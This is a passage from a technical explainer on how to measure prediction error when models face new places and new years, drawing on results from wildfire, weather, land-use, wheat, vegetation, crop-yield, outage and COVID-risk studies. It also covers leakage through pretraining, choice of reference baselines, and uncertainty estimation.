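| New regions, seen years | 383 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| New regions, new year | 56 | 0.175 | 0.144 |

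The benchmark has no test set for seen regions in seen years, so the three gaps and the interaction are unknown. The spatial gap must still exceed the temporal gap by 0.067, because the missing score cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. The table also gives the performance loss from a new year in new regions, 0.043, and from new regions in a new year, 0.110.

Some of these differences may arise because some fires are harder to predict. The dilation rule involves no training, yet it also scored 0.037 lower in new regions than in the new year. In the new regions, it scored higher in 2024 than in earlier years, while the U-Net scored lower. This makes harder fires a less likely explanation for the U-Net's lower 2024 score there, but 56 fires from one season are weak evidence.

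The validation data could supply the missing combination, seen regions in seen years. For each year from 2017 to 2023, the benchmark holds out one cluster for validation and trains on the other seven. If the held-out cluster changes from year to year, the 108 validation fires come from regions and years that also appear in training. The model's score on them would be somewhat too good if the researchers also used these fires to choose between versions of the model.

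### Two of the four scores: Vernier

Shah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored their weather predictor, Vernier, at the same held-out stations in the training years and in a new year. Vernier takes forecasts from HRRR, an American weather model with a 3 km grid, corrects their errors and refines them to 100 metres. It learns the corrections from weather station measurements.

The researchers divided the area that HRRR covers into 3,554 usable cells of 50 by 50 km. They assigned 80% of the cells to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, with a similar mix of terrain, land surface and station density in each group. They trained Vernier on data from 45,657 stations over 2017–2025. The spatial holdout covers the stations in the test cells over those years, and the joint holdout covers the stations in the test cells from January to September 2026. The table gives mean absolute errors for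 the single-forecast version of Vernier and for uncorrected HRRR.

| | Vernier, 2017–2025 | Vernier, 2026 | HRRR, 2017–2025 | HRRR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (m/s) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| Wind direction (degrees) | 32.24 | 33.45 | 35.85 | 36.98 |
| Temperature (°C) | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.71 |
| Dew point (°C) | 1.52 | 1.57 | 2.39 | 2.53 |

At stations Vernier had never trained on, its errors for wind speed and temperature were almost unchanged in a new year. Its errors for wind direction and dew point rose slightly, but so did HRRR's.

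The two test periods also differ in ways unrelated to ageing. The 2026 data lack October to December and come from 3,482 test stations, compared with 5,530 in the earlier years. The 2026 forecasts also reach further ahead, because HRRR's maximum forecast length rose from 18 to 36 hours in July 2018 and to 48 hours in December 2020, and Shah and colleagues sampled from whatever forecasts were available. Vernier's errors for temperature and dew point grow with forecast length, so the longer forecasts could account for the small rise in dew-point error. Rescoring both periods on the same months, stations and forecast lengths would show whether any effect of time remains.

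These scores are E_S and E_TS, so their difference is the error that a new time adds in new places, but they do not show how much error a new place adds. The paper also reports 2026 errors of 0.73 m/s for wind speed, 1.19 °C for temperature and 1.52 °C for dew point at stations that supplied training data. But these come from a second model, which was trained on all eligible stations with a penalty against spurious detail in the wind field, and tested on a different sample. A model trained with the same penalty but without the test stations had errors of 0.85, 1.28 and 1.56. The differences of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.04 are therefore only a rough guide to the error that a new place adds in 2026. Scoring the first model at its own training stations in 2026 would give a better estimate and need no new training.

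A new place in this holdout is also a mild change, since every test station still has training stations nearby. For a harder test, Shah and colleagues retrained Vernier twice, once without the Great Plains and once without the Cold Deserts of the American West, with a 20 km buffer around each. Vernier's temperature error was about 26% below HRRR's in the ordinary spatial holdout, but only 12–13% below in the Great Plains. Its wind-speed error rose from 0.84 m/s to 0.98 in the Great Plains and 1.09 in the Cold Deserts. They scored these models only on 2017–2025, so they did not test whether a new year raises the error more in a region without training stations than it did at the scattered test stations.

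### Inputs and pretraining that reach into a holdout

Shah and colleagues held out the measurements at the test stations, but Vernier still received the terrain there and a set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network called OlmoEarth computes from satellite images. Without the embeddings, Vernier's wind-speed error at held-out validation stations rose by 0.18 m/s, about a fifth. Its good results at new stations therefore depend partly on satellite images of their surroundings. The test is fair because someone who wants a forecast for a hillside without a station can obtain the same kind of images.

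Time is different because nobody can obtain images from the future. Each embedding summarises a calendar year. For January to August, Vernier uses the previous year's embedding, but for September to December it uses the current year's, which can include images taken after the forecast. For 2026 it always uses the 2025 embedding. The scores for 2017–2025 may therefore benefit slightly from images taken after the forecast, while the 2026 scores do not.

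*DailyWildfireCAN* had a more serious problem of this kind. Its maps of past forest disturbances were made in retrospect, so they could show how far a fire that was still burning would eventually spread. The researchers rebuilt the fire layer using only fires from earlier years.

Pretraining can bring in the same information less visibly. Suppose the ministry uses a network pretrained on satellite images of every county from 2000 to 2019, without any yields. Its errors for new counties are fair, because the ministry can also get images from across the border. But its errors for 2016–2019 are probably too low for a forecast, because the network has already learned from images of those harvests. E_T and E_TS would be too small, while E_0 and E_S would not, so the ministry would underestimate how much error a change in time adds relative to a change in place. If the pretraining also used yields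 from the 40 held-out counties, or crop maps based on them, those counties would no longer be new places.

*Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), which draws on the WorldCereal crop-mapping project, advises users of pretrained models to withhold whole regions in one test and the latest year in another. It describes the first as a test for regions with few or no training labels, which is accurate even if pretraining included images of those regions. The second test simulates forecasting only if the pretraining data end before the withheld year.

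The same question arises for *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026), which leaves out one event date at a time and, in some runs, uses embeddings from a pretrained weather model, Prithvi WxC. If that model's pretraining data included the weather on those dates, those runs held out the outages but not the weather.

A stricter approach is to control the pretraining as well. *SPEAR NeXT Causal Latent Forecasting Across Multiple Horizons* (2026) trains one satellite-image model for India and another for the contiguous United States, with no shared pretraining samples. It excludes the held-out image sequences from training, normalisation and model selection, and in temporal tests it also excludes the test years from the training data. Few users can repeat the pretraining of a large model in this way.

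Without such control, a small gap is hard to interpret. On the Canadian fires, the U-Net's score fell by 0.110 between seen and new regions in 2024. The score fell by 0.094 for a model built on OlmoEarth and by 0.049 for one built on DINOv3, another pretrained network. Pretraining may have made these two models more robust, or the pretraining data may have included images of the held-out regions. The DINOv3 model also scored lower on the seen regions, 0.238 compared with the U-Net's 0.285, so its score had less room to fall.

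The simplest safeguard for the new-time test sets is to use only years after the last pretraining image. If the ministry's network was pretrained on images up to 2019, none of the years the ministry has recorded qualifies, and the ministry will have to wait for yields from 2020 or later.

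## What a generalisation gap is measured against

The temporal, spatial and joint gaps are all measured relative to E_0, the error in familiar counties and years. If 2016–2019 or the 40 held-out counties are hard for any predictor, the gaps include that difficulty as well as the error added by the shift. To separate the two, the ministry needs to know what error it could have reached on the same test records if it had trained on data like them.

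### Cost and difficulty

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the shifted test data, and let f_P and f_Q be predictors trained on data from each. The usual gap is the error of f_P on Q minus its error on P. It has two parts:

Err(f_P; Q) − Err(f_P; P) = [Err(f_P; Q) − Err(f_Q; Q)] + [Err(f_Q; Q) − Err(f_P; P)].

The first bracket compares two predictors on the same test data, so it measures the error added by training on a different distribution. The second is the difference in difficulty, and it can be negative. In the soil example, the predictor based on rainfall had an RMSE of 0.8 in the region where it was trained and 1.5 across the border, a gap of 0.7. A predictor fitted across the border had an RMSE of 0.6 there. The shift therefore added 0.9 to the RMSE, more than the whole gap, because the mostly sandy region is easier to predict.

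Koh and colleagues illustrate this argument with a program that finds wheat heads, the spikes that hold the grain, in photographs of fields. Suppose the program is trained on European fields and is less accurate on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads overlap and are harder to tell apart, so even a program trained on those fields would miss many of them. Comparing the European-trained program's scores on the two continents would then overstate how much the shift reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data, much as Luu and colleagues did when they fixed the test period.

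A ministry deciding whether to pay for new yield surveys needs to separate the error caused by the shift from the error caused by the difficulty of the prediction task itself, because local training data can remove only the first. If the ministry only wants to know how large its errors will be, the total is enough.

### Kinds of reference

Koh and colleagues describe five reference scores that a benchmark can compare with the score under shift.

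| Reference | Training data | Test data | Same test data as under shift? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Like the shifted test data | Shifted test set | Yes | Needs as many labelled records from the new places or times as the original training set has |
| Mixed-to-test | A mixture of both kinds | Shifted test set | Yes | Needs some of those records, and the predictor has to fit both kinds at once |
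| Train-to-train | Original training data | Held-out records like them | No | Includes any difference in difficulty |
| Random split | Everything, shuffled | A random part of everything | No | Changes the test set along with the training set |
| Average | Original training data | All groups together, as a reference for the worst group | No | Some groups may be harder for any predictor |

The test-to-test comparison most directly isolates the drop in performance caused by the shift, but Koh and colleagues did not use it for any of their ten datasets because most of the labelled data were in the training sets. They used the mixed-to-test comparison for four datasets, including those for wheat heads, land use and poverty mapping. To keep the comparison fair, they replaced some of the original training records with records from the test distribution instead of adding to them, so the training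 set stayed about the same size.

Train-to-train is the easiest reference to obtain, since both scores come from one predictor. It works well if the training and test places are interchangeable. Koh and colleagues used it for photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, which they had divided at random between training and testing. With that many cameras, the two groups should be about equally hard on average, but we can't expect the same of Europe and North America.

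Training a reference predictor on test-like data can exaggerate the effect of shift, because it can put near-copies of the test examples back into training. Under Yuval and Rosset's model, with the standard deviations used before and no shift, a predictor that has learned everything it can about a familiar county has a mean squared error of 0.25 in a seen year and 0.61 in a new one. If the ministry moves half of its 2018 yields into training and tests on the other half, the reference error is 0.25, and shift appears to add 0.36 to the error. The difference arises because the reference predictor was trained on yields from 2018, not because the distribution changed.

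The ministry can avoid this by leaving the whole test year out of the reference training set while including other recent years. For 2018, it would train the reference on a mixture of older records and those from 2016, 2017 and 2019. Using yields from 2019 is harmless because the reference is not meant to be a forecast. It measures how well a predictor trained on recent conditions can do in a year left out of its training data. In the example without shift, this reference would also have an error of 0.61, so the difference attributed to shift would be zero. For a new region, the ministry can hold out blocks of counties within that region in the same way.

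### Wheat heads on three continents

The wheat dataset contains 6,515 images from 47 sessions, each taken at one place and time with one sensor. Koh and colleagues trained a detector on 18 European sessions and tested it on 11 sessions in Australia and 10 in North America. They scored each image by dividing the number of correctly found heads by the total of correct finds, missed heads and false alarms, then averaged the scores within each session and then across sessions.

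| Training data | Test data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Europe, held-out images | 77.1 |
| Europe | Australia and North America | 51.2 |
| Europe | Half of the images from each Australian and North American session | 49.6 |
| Europe, with the other half mixed in | The same half | 63.3 |

The train-to-train gap is 25.9 points and the mixed-to-test gap is 13.7, so about half of the drop remained when some of the training images came from the test sessions.

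The true effect of the shift could be larger or smaller than 13.7 points. Only about a quarter of the mixed training set came from the test sessions, so a detector trained on more of those images might have scored higher than 63.3%. But the mixed detector trained on images taken in the same session as its test images, often of the same crop in the same light. A detector trained on other North American sessions would lack that advantage and might have scored lower.

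The results for single sessions show both difficulty and shift. At a site in Arizona, the photographs had strong contrast and leaves hid some of the heads. The mixed detector reached only 49% and 35% in two sessions there, so the images were hard even for a detector trained on similar ones. In four sessions in Kansas, the mixed detector reached 68–74%, so those images were not especially hard. The European detector scored about 20 points lower on them, and shift is a better explanation for its errors than difficulty.

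### Land use from satellite images

FMoW-WILDS is the land-use dataset on which accuracy in Africa fell to 32%. Each satellite image must be assigned to one of 62 categories, such as school or shopping mall. Koh and colleagues trained a network on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested it on 22,108 images from 2016 onwards. For the mixed-to-test reference, they trained on the same number of images, half from before 2013 and half from later years.

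| Accuracy (%) | Before 2013, average | From 2016, average | Last year (2017) | From 2016, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official training set | 59.7 | 53.0 | 48.1 | 32.3 |
| Mixed training set | 59.0 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 48.6 |
| Difference | 0.7 | −4.4 | −6.2 | −16.3 |

The official split holds out years but not regions. Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania all supply images to the training set and to both test sets. The early and late test images both come from exact locations absent from the training set, so new locations don't explain the drop between them. A low score for Africa in this test therefore doesn't measure how well the network transfers to an unseen continent.

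Average accuracy was 6.7 points below the score on early images, and accuracy in the last year was 11.6 points below it. Against the mixed reference, the gaps were 4.4 and 6.2 points. Roughly a third of the average drop and nearly half of the last-year drop remained even when the network had trained on recent images.

The worst-region scores can come from different regions. Accuracy in the worst region fell by 26.0 points, from 58.3% to 32.3%, but the worst region was usually Europe before 2013 and Africa afterwards. Accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8 points, from 69.1% to 32.3%. The mixed reference of 48.6% is also a worst-region score, and that region may not have been Africa. Africa must have scored at least 48.6%, so training on the mixed set raised accuracy there by at least 16.3 points.

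Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found that accuracy on FMoW-WILDS varied little across years or regions separately but a great deal across combinations of the two. A table of scores for each combination of region and year would therefore be more informative than the average and worst-region scores alone.

A smaller gap also doesn't mean a better predictor. CORAL, a training method meant to make a network's internal features similar across years, reduced the worst-region gap from 26.0 to 23.3 points, but its accuracy was lower in both periods, at 55.0% and 31.7%. Fine-tuning a pretrained network can widen the gap. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning often improves the score on familiar data and lowers it under shift.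 Readers need both scores because the gap alone doesn't show which one changed.

Scores on the later images have risen considerably since the benchmark appeared. In *Proposal2Adapter*, Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026) report 58.95% on average and 46.48% in the worst region. Their method builds on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and adapts it to new conditions using a few unlabelled images. They note that an earlier method, DA-MergeLoRA, scored higher in the worst region but lower on average.

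The new average is higher than the old mixed-to-test reference of 57.4%, but the shift could still be lowering accuracy. CLIP is a stronger starting point than the network behind the old reference, so training a CLIP-based classifier on images from both periods would probably raise the reference too. A reference score applies only to one method and one amount of training data, so researchers have to recompute it whenever either changes.

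Current benchmarks still measure the gap against different baselines. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports the drop in performance on FMoW-WILDS from held-out images of the training years to later test images, a train-to-train comparison. *PLANTEUR* (2026), a benchmark for mapping crop types in the tropics, holds out one island at a time. It also reports the accuracy models can achieve with labels from the target region, and how far a few local labels close the gap. A ministry could use this last result to decide how many fields to survey.

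### Correcting the four errors for difficulty

In the example with errors of 10, 13, 16 and 21, suppose predictors trained on suitable data could reach reference errors of 10, 12, 11 and 13 on the same test sets.

| Test set | Error | Attainable error | Gap from E_0 | Extra difficulty | Cost of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen place, seen time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seen place, new time | 13 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
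| New place, seen time | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| New place, new time | 21 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The spatial gap is twice the temporal gap, but better training data could remove five times as much error after the spatial shift as after the temporal one. Most of the temporal gap came from years that were harder to predict, so better training data could lower the ministry's error in its own counties only from 13 to 12. Training on yields from the new places could lower the error there from 16 to 11.

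The interaction is still 2, because the extra difficulties of 2 and 1 add up to the 3 in the bottom row and cancel out. If the attainable error for new places in new times were 15 instead of 13, the degradation from both shifts together would be 6 and the interaction would vanish. The interaction in raw error would then come entirely from records that were especially hard to predict. An interaction between raw errors therefore doesn't prove that one shift makes the other more harmful.

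The correction requires the ministry to train a separate reference predictor for each shifted test set, using as many records as it used for the original predictor. Noise in each reference predictor also adds noise to the estimated effect of the shift. The ministry can make the correction for its 40 held-out counties because it has their yields. It has no yields for the counties across the border, so it can only assume that they are similarly difficult to predict.

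### Greenness across Europe

If nobody can train a reference predictor, a simple rule that needs no training can give some idea of difficulty, as the dilation rule did for the Canadian fires. *Multi-modal learning for geospatial vegetation forecasting* (Benson, Robin and colleagues, 2023) used such a rule alongside a nearly complete crossed holdout.

Their dataset, GreenEarthNet, covers Europe in squares 2.56 km wide. The task is to predict a satellite measure of how green the vegetation is over the next 100 days, given images from the past 50 days, the terrain, and the weather both before and during the forecast. The weather is what actually occurred, not a forecast. Benson and colleagues trained a neural network called Contextformer on 23,816 samples from 2017–2020 and tested it in three ways:

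- for new years, on 2021–2022 at locations close to the training ones
- for new places, on 2017–2019 at 800 locations outside the training regions
- for both, on 2021–2022 at those same outside locations

No test covers places and years that both appear in the training data. The 2020 validation set comes close, but the researchers used it to decide when to stop training.

The simple rule is a seasonal average: it predicts each pixel's usual greenness at that time of year. In the table, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual greenness, unlike the R² used for yields. The margins are Contextformer's improvements over the seasonal average.

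| Test set | R², Contextformer | R², seasonal average | R² margin | RMSE, Contextformer | RMSE, seasonal average | RMSE margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New years | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| New places | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Contextformer's raw R² is higher when both the place and the time are new than when only the place is. The seasonal average's R² also rose, from 0.50 to 0.56, at the same 800 locations. The timing of greening and browning was apparently more regular in 2021–2022, which made those years easier to predict by this measure. Relative to the seasonal average, Contextformer did slightly worse in the new years.

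Contextformer and the seasonal average each had an R² 0.08 lower in new places than in new years. Judged by R², the new places in 2017–2019 were simply harder to predict, and the network's advantage over the seasonal average was the same in both tests.

By RMSE, the results look quite different. Contextformer has no advantage in new places and its largest advantage when both are new. To see why, write the mean squared error for one pixel as

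MSE = (m_p − m_y)² + (σ_p − σ_y)² + 2 · σ_p · σ_y · (1 − r),

where m_p and m_y are the means of the predicted and actual greenness, σ_p and σ_y are their standard deviations, and r is their correlation. R² depends only on r, so it misses errors of level, as the correlations for the poverty maps did. If a pixel follows its usual pattern but is 0.1 less green on every date, the seasonal average has an R² of 1 and an RMSE of 0.1.

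Contextformer can avoid this kind of error because it starts from the latest cloud-free image and predicts the change from there. The seasonal average does not reflect how green the current year is. Its RMSE at the outside locations rose from 0.15 to 0.19 in 2021–2022 even as its R² improved, so the level of greenness, or the size of its seasonal swing, was probably less typical in those years. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which also penalises errors of level, supports this explanation. For new years, the seasonal average scored −0.34 and Contextformer 0.09, a much wider margin than in R².

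Neither margin measures how much a shift degrades a predictor. The seasonal average is computed from earlier images of the test pixel itself, so no place is new to it. It is also a poor guide to difficulty in an unusual year, which is hard to predict from an average but may be easy for a network that receives weather data. If the average came mostly from 2017–2020, it would already contain the greenness it had to predict in the test of new places, which alone could explain its low RMSE there. The scores are rounded to two decimals, so each margin could be off by almost 0.01, and the drop in the R² margin from 0.04 to 0.02 could be close to zero.

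Retraining Contextformer with some of the outside locations included, then testing it on the rest, would better measure its loss in new places. *UniTS* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares a newer network with Contextformer on GreenEarthNet, but gives only one score per measure for the whole test set. The newer network had a slightly lower RMSE for greenness (0.107 compared with 0.109), but matched the spatial pattern slightly less well (0.701 compared with 0.706). These scores don't show whether its RMSE advantage holds in new places.

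The choice of metric also changes the ranking of models on FMoW-WILDS. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers by accuracy and by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct category. A confident mistake raises this loss far more than a hesitant one.

| Classifier | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy from 2016 | Loss before 2013 | Loss from 2016 |
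|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 2.84 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.53 | 2.78 | 3.50 |
| DenseNet, invariance penalty | 0.59 | 0.51 | 2.44 | 2.94 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 2.75 | 3.55 |

The DenseNet trained with a penalty meant to stop it from relying on relationships that change between domains had the lowest accuracy on the later images but the second-lowest loss. The fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy fell by five points, while its loss hardly rose. Accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who only needs the most likely category, but loss matters more if the probabilities will be combined with other evidence.

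### How many regions and how many years?

The standard deviations that Koh and colleagues report with their scores measure how much the results vary across repeated training runs of the same network, not how much they would vary in other years or regions. For a claim about new regions, the sample size is the number of regions tested, regardless of how many images or fields each one contains.

The earlier formula for the uncertainty from test years needs one more term for regions. Suppose the extra loss of the ministry's predictor, compared with its reference, varies by region, by year and by combination of the two, with standard deviations σ_b, σ_a and σ_e. If these variations are independent, the average over n regions and m years has variance

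σ_b²/n + σ_a²/m + σ_e²/(mn).

If the ministry's 40 held-out counties form five separate blocks, n is 5 rather than 40. With σ_b = 0.5, σ_a = 0.3 and σ_e = 0.4, the standard error over four test years is 0.28. Doubling the number of blocks would lower it to 0.23, but with only four years, no number of blocks could bring it below 0.15.

The ministry can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole regions and whole years:

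1. Draw regions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the years.
3. Keep every test record whose region and year both came up, and count it as often as that combination did.
4. Compute both predictors' errors on these records and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

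The ministry should resample only the years when the claim is about new years in the same counties, and only the regions when the claim is about new counties in the same years. It should score both predictors on the same draw each time, because otherwise one could look worse just by chance, for example if its draw included many hard regions.

The wheat results show how much the unit matters. Averaging the mixed-to-test gaps of the 21 sessions within each country gives these figures:

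| Country | Sessions | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 22.5 |
| Mexico | 3 | 11.8 |
| Australia | 11 | 10.5 |
| Canada | 1 | 1.2 |

If all 21 sessions were independent, the average gap of 13.7 would have a standard error of 1.8. But sessions at one site often share a sensor and varieties of wheat. For a claim about a new country, there are only four observations, with an average of 11.5 and a standard error of 4.4. Assuming these four values are roughly normal, the usual 95% interval for their mean runs from −2 to 25 points. The European detector clearly did worse in these sessions, but four countries are too few to estimate closely the size of the loss in a fifth.

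Resampling would not solve this, because four countries are too few to show how much countries differ. The problem is worse for GreenEarthNet's new years, because there are only two, and a resample can contain only 2021 twice, 2022 twice, or one of each. Benson and colleagues found that Contextformer's advantage over the seasonal average was highly significant across pixels, and also on subsets of 100 squares. This is good evidence that it did better in 2021 and 2022, but not evidence about other years, since pixels across a whole region share the same weather. Contextformer's scores varied noticeably between the two years, with better predictions in 2022 until September and in 2021 after that.

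The last-year score on FMoW-WILDS comes from a single year, so its uncertainty across years cannot be measured. The worst-region score tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores and the region that comes last is often one that was also unlucky. This matters most when regions are small. *Chaos Is a LADDER* makes this point about the wildlife-camera dataset, where some test locations have only a handful of photographs and one mistake can decide the worst score.

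With two or three test years, the ministry should print the error for each year instead of an interval.

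## What studies using both holdouts have found

The ministry has no yields from across the border, so it might look to other fields for a hint of whether the new place or the new year will add more error. Several studies have scored the same kind of predictor under both holdouts, and the results differ on whether a new place or a new time degraded predictions more. Most trained a separate predictor for each test, so readers have to check which reference score each gap is measured from.

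### Where a new place cost more

Chakravarty (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, used two neural networks to predict corn and soybean yields for 2017–2022 in about 1,200 US counties across seven farming regions. GNN-RNN uses several years of weather and passes information between neighbouring counties, while MMST-ViT combines weather with satellite images. Accuracy fell moderately when the models forecast a year ahead, but R² was often negative when a whole region was held out.

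The table gives GNN-RNN's RMSE for 2022 in bushels per acre.

| Crop | Test region | Trained on that region | Trained on three other regions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean | Eastern Uplands | 5.46 | 6.92 | 27% |
| Soybean | Heartland | 6.15 | 9.75 | 59% |
| Soybean | Northern Great Plains | 7.11 | 11.11 | 56% |
| Corn | Eastern Uplands | 26.69 | 27.62 | 3% |
| Corn | Heartland | 22.67 | 27.75 | 22% |
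| Corn | Northern Great Plains | 21.65 | 32.07 | 48% |

Both columns use the same test region and year, so a harder region cannot explain the increases. The increases measure what a new place adds in a new year, but not what the new year adds by itself, and they come from only one test year, 2022.

The Prairie Gateway, a partly dry region in the southern plains, appears to be the hardest region to transfer to, and it is also hard for predictors trained there. MMST-ViT's soybean error there was 24.48 with local training and lower with training on each of four other regions. Chakravarty attributes the difficulty to the semi-arid climate, irrigation missing from the inputs, and too few yield records. For GNN-RNN, shift mattered in addition to the region's own difficulty. Its soybean error was 11.71 with local training and between 19 and 28 with training on each of five of the six other regions.

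*FLUXtrapolation* also reports larger errors in new places. For water loss from soil and plants, the best model's median RMSE was 3.9 in new years at known sites, 4.7 at randomly chosen new sites and 5.6 when the 40 hottest sites were the new ones. However, much of this rise may occur because the new sites are inherently harder to predict. At the 90th percentile of the test errors, the best model's RMSEs were 6.4, 7.3 and 8.4 in the three tests, about half the 13, 14 and 16 from always predicting a constant. This comparison is imperfect because the constant comes from the training sites, so its error also rises if hot sites lose more water on average.

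### Where a new time cost more

*Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* covers 28 days of widespread outages on the US East Coast between 2018 and 2023. The researchers trained XGBoost to predict outages by county and day. In separate tests, they held out a random fifth of the records, each of 13 states in turn, and each of the 28 days in turn. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

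| Outcome | Inputs | Random split | New state | New event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers without power | Weather | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| Share of customers without power | Weather and tree density | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| Share of customers without power | Prithvi embeddings | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.088 |
| Number of customers without power | Weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Number of customers without power | Weather and tree density | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
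| Number of customers without power | Prithvi embeddings | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

Performance fell more for a new event than for a new state in every row. When the researchers held out a state, the training data still included the same storm's damage in neighbouring states. When they held out an event, the training data included nothing from that storm and covered only 27 other days. Differences in how hard the test records are to predict probably explain little of this gap, because both holdouts eventually test every state and every event. The two holdouts do weight the records differently, since a small state counts as much as a large one in the average.

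How much the error rises in a new place also depends on how the outcome is defined. With weather inputs, moving to a new state raised the error by 2% when the outcome was the share of customers, but by 21% when it was the number of customers. The number depends on how many people live in a county, which weather data do not indicate.

The researchers also compared XGBoost with a null model that predicts the mean of the test records. On new events, XGBoost consistently did better only for hurricane outages measured as a share of customers. The comparison favors the null model, because nobody would know the mean outage of a coming storm in advance.

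Williamson, Tazare and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, used health records on the OpenSAFELY platform to predict each person's risk of dying from causes related to COVID-19 within 28 days. They studied nearly 12 million adults in England between March and June 2020, of whom 7,999 died of such causes. They tested their models on new places by refitting them without one of seven regions at a time, and on a later period by refitting them without the last 28 days.

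The models ranked people well under both holdouts. The c-statistic was 0.94 in the omitted period and usually above 0.9 in the omitted regions, with a low of 0.86 in the North West during the first 28 days. Including the North West in the training data did not improve the c-statistic there, so leaving out the region did not cause the low score.

The predicted level of risk was less reliable. A model that ignored how many people were infected predicted a mean risk of 0.0037% for the last period, but the actual figure was 0.0104%. It made the same prediction when its training data included that period, so the error came from the missing infection data rather than from testing on an unseen period.

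Williamson and colleagues also fitted a model that includes estimates of current infections, which allows a cleaner comparison of time and place. The actual mean risk in the last period was 0.0104% in each row of this table.

| Training data | Mean predicted risk in the last period |
|---|---|
| All regions and dates | 0.0128% |
| Without the last 28 days | 0.0195% |
| Without the region being predicted | 0.0126% |

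The last row averages the seven regional predictions, weighted by population. Leaving out the region hardly changed this average, whereas leaving out the last period raised it by half. But the average hides large regional errors, such as in London, where the predicted risk was three times the actual risk. The model was also trained on a period of rising infections and a peak, so the last weeks, when infections were falling, were unlike most of its training data.

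### Two outcomes in the same counties

Whether time or place matters more can depend on the kind of outcome being predicted, even when the places and models are nearly the same. In *Dynamic Spatial Bayesian Machine Learning Model*, Olayinka and Olayinka (2026) compared eight models on two sets of US county data. One outcome is the expected adult income rank, from 0 to 1, of children born in each county between 1978 and 1992. The other is the logarithm of each county's median household income from 2005 to 2024. They held out random records, a fifth of the counties, or the final birth cohort or year.

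DSP-BART-HS, their own model, combines decision trees with county effects that can drift over time. Rao–Yu is a standard model for small areas, SAF is a random forest with a spatial adjustment, and MTS-CAR-X fits a time series to each county. The table gives RMSEs.

| Model | Rank: random | Rank: new counties | Rank: final cohort | Income: random | Income: new counties | Income: final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
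| DSP-BART-HS | 0.0307 | 0.0306 | 0.0310 | 0.0557 | 0.0775 | 0.1027 |
| Rao–Yu | 0.0310 | 0.0416 | 0.0333 | 0.0469 | 0.1020 | 0.5727 |
| SAF | 0.0327 | 0.0322 | 0.0338 | 0.1806 | 0.1873 | 0.3591 |
| MTS-CAR-X | 0.0355 | – | 0.0303 | 0.1627 | – | 0.0696 |

For income ranks, neither a new county nor a new cohort measurably raised DSP-BART-HS's error. Across 20 repeats of the county split, its error ranged from 0.0304 to 0.0340, so the differences in its row of the table are too small to interpret. Rao–Yu lost much more accuracy in new counties than in the final cohort.

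For household income, errors increased far more in the final year than in new counties for all three models that have both scores. An error of 0.36 on the log scale means predictions are about 30% too low, if the model underestimates. Olayinka and Olayinka do not determine the cause, but a trend is a likely explanation, since incomes in dollars, unlike ranks within one country, can rise everywhere at once. A model that fails to continue the trend can still do well in a new county, because the training data cover all the same years.

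MTS-CAR-X had the lowest error for the final year, and for each of the four preceding years when the researchers moved the cutoff back. But it did so poorly in trial runs on unseen counties that they left it out of the comparison for those counties.

Some of the inputs date from 2023, after most of the outcomes, so the tests do not show how well anyone could have forecast those outcomes at the time.

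### When the held-out data are only easier or harder

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two general-purpose forecasting networks, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on traffic data. They used the networks as released, without training them on that data, and compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and one cluster of road sensors with the rest.

They also measured how severe each shift was using the Wasserstein distance, the average difference between the two sorted sets of readings. Distances are in miles per hour for Los Angeles and the Bay Area and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego. The changes are in Chronos-2's mean absolute error.

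| Data | Weekend: distance | Weekend: change | Off-peak: distance | Off-peak: change | Sensor cluster: distance | Sensor cluster: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4.3 | −2% | 6.8 | −28% | 5.5 | +19% |
| Bay Area | 4.2 | −51% | 7.4 | −53% | 3.5 | −20% |
| San Diego | 55.1 | +29% | 142.2 | −34% | 92.6 | −26% |

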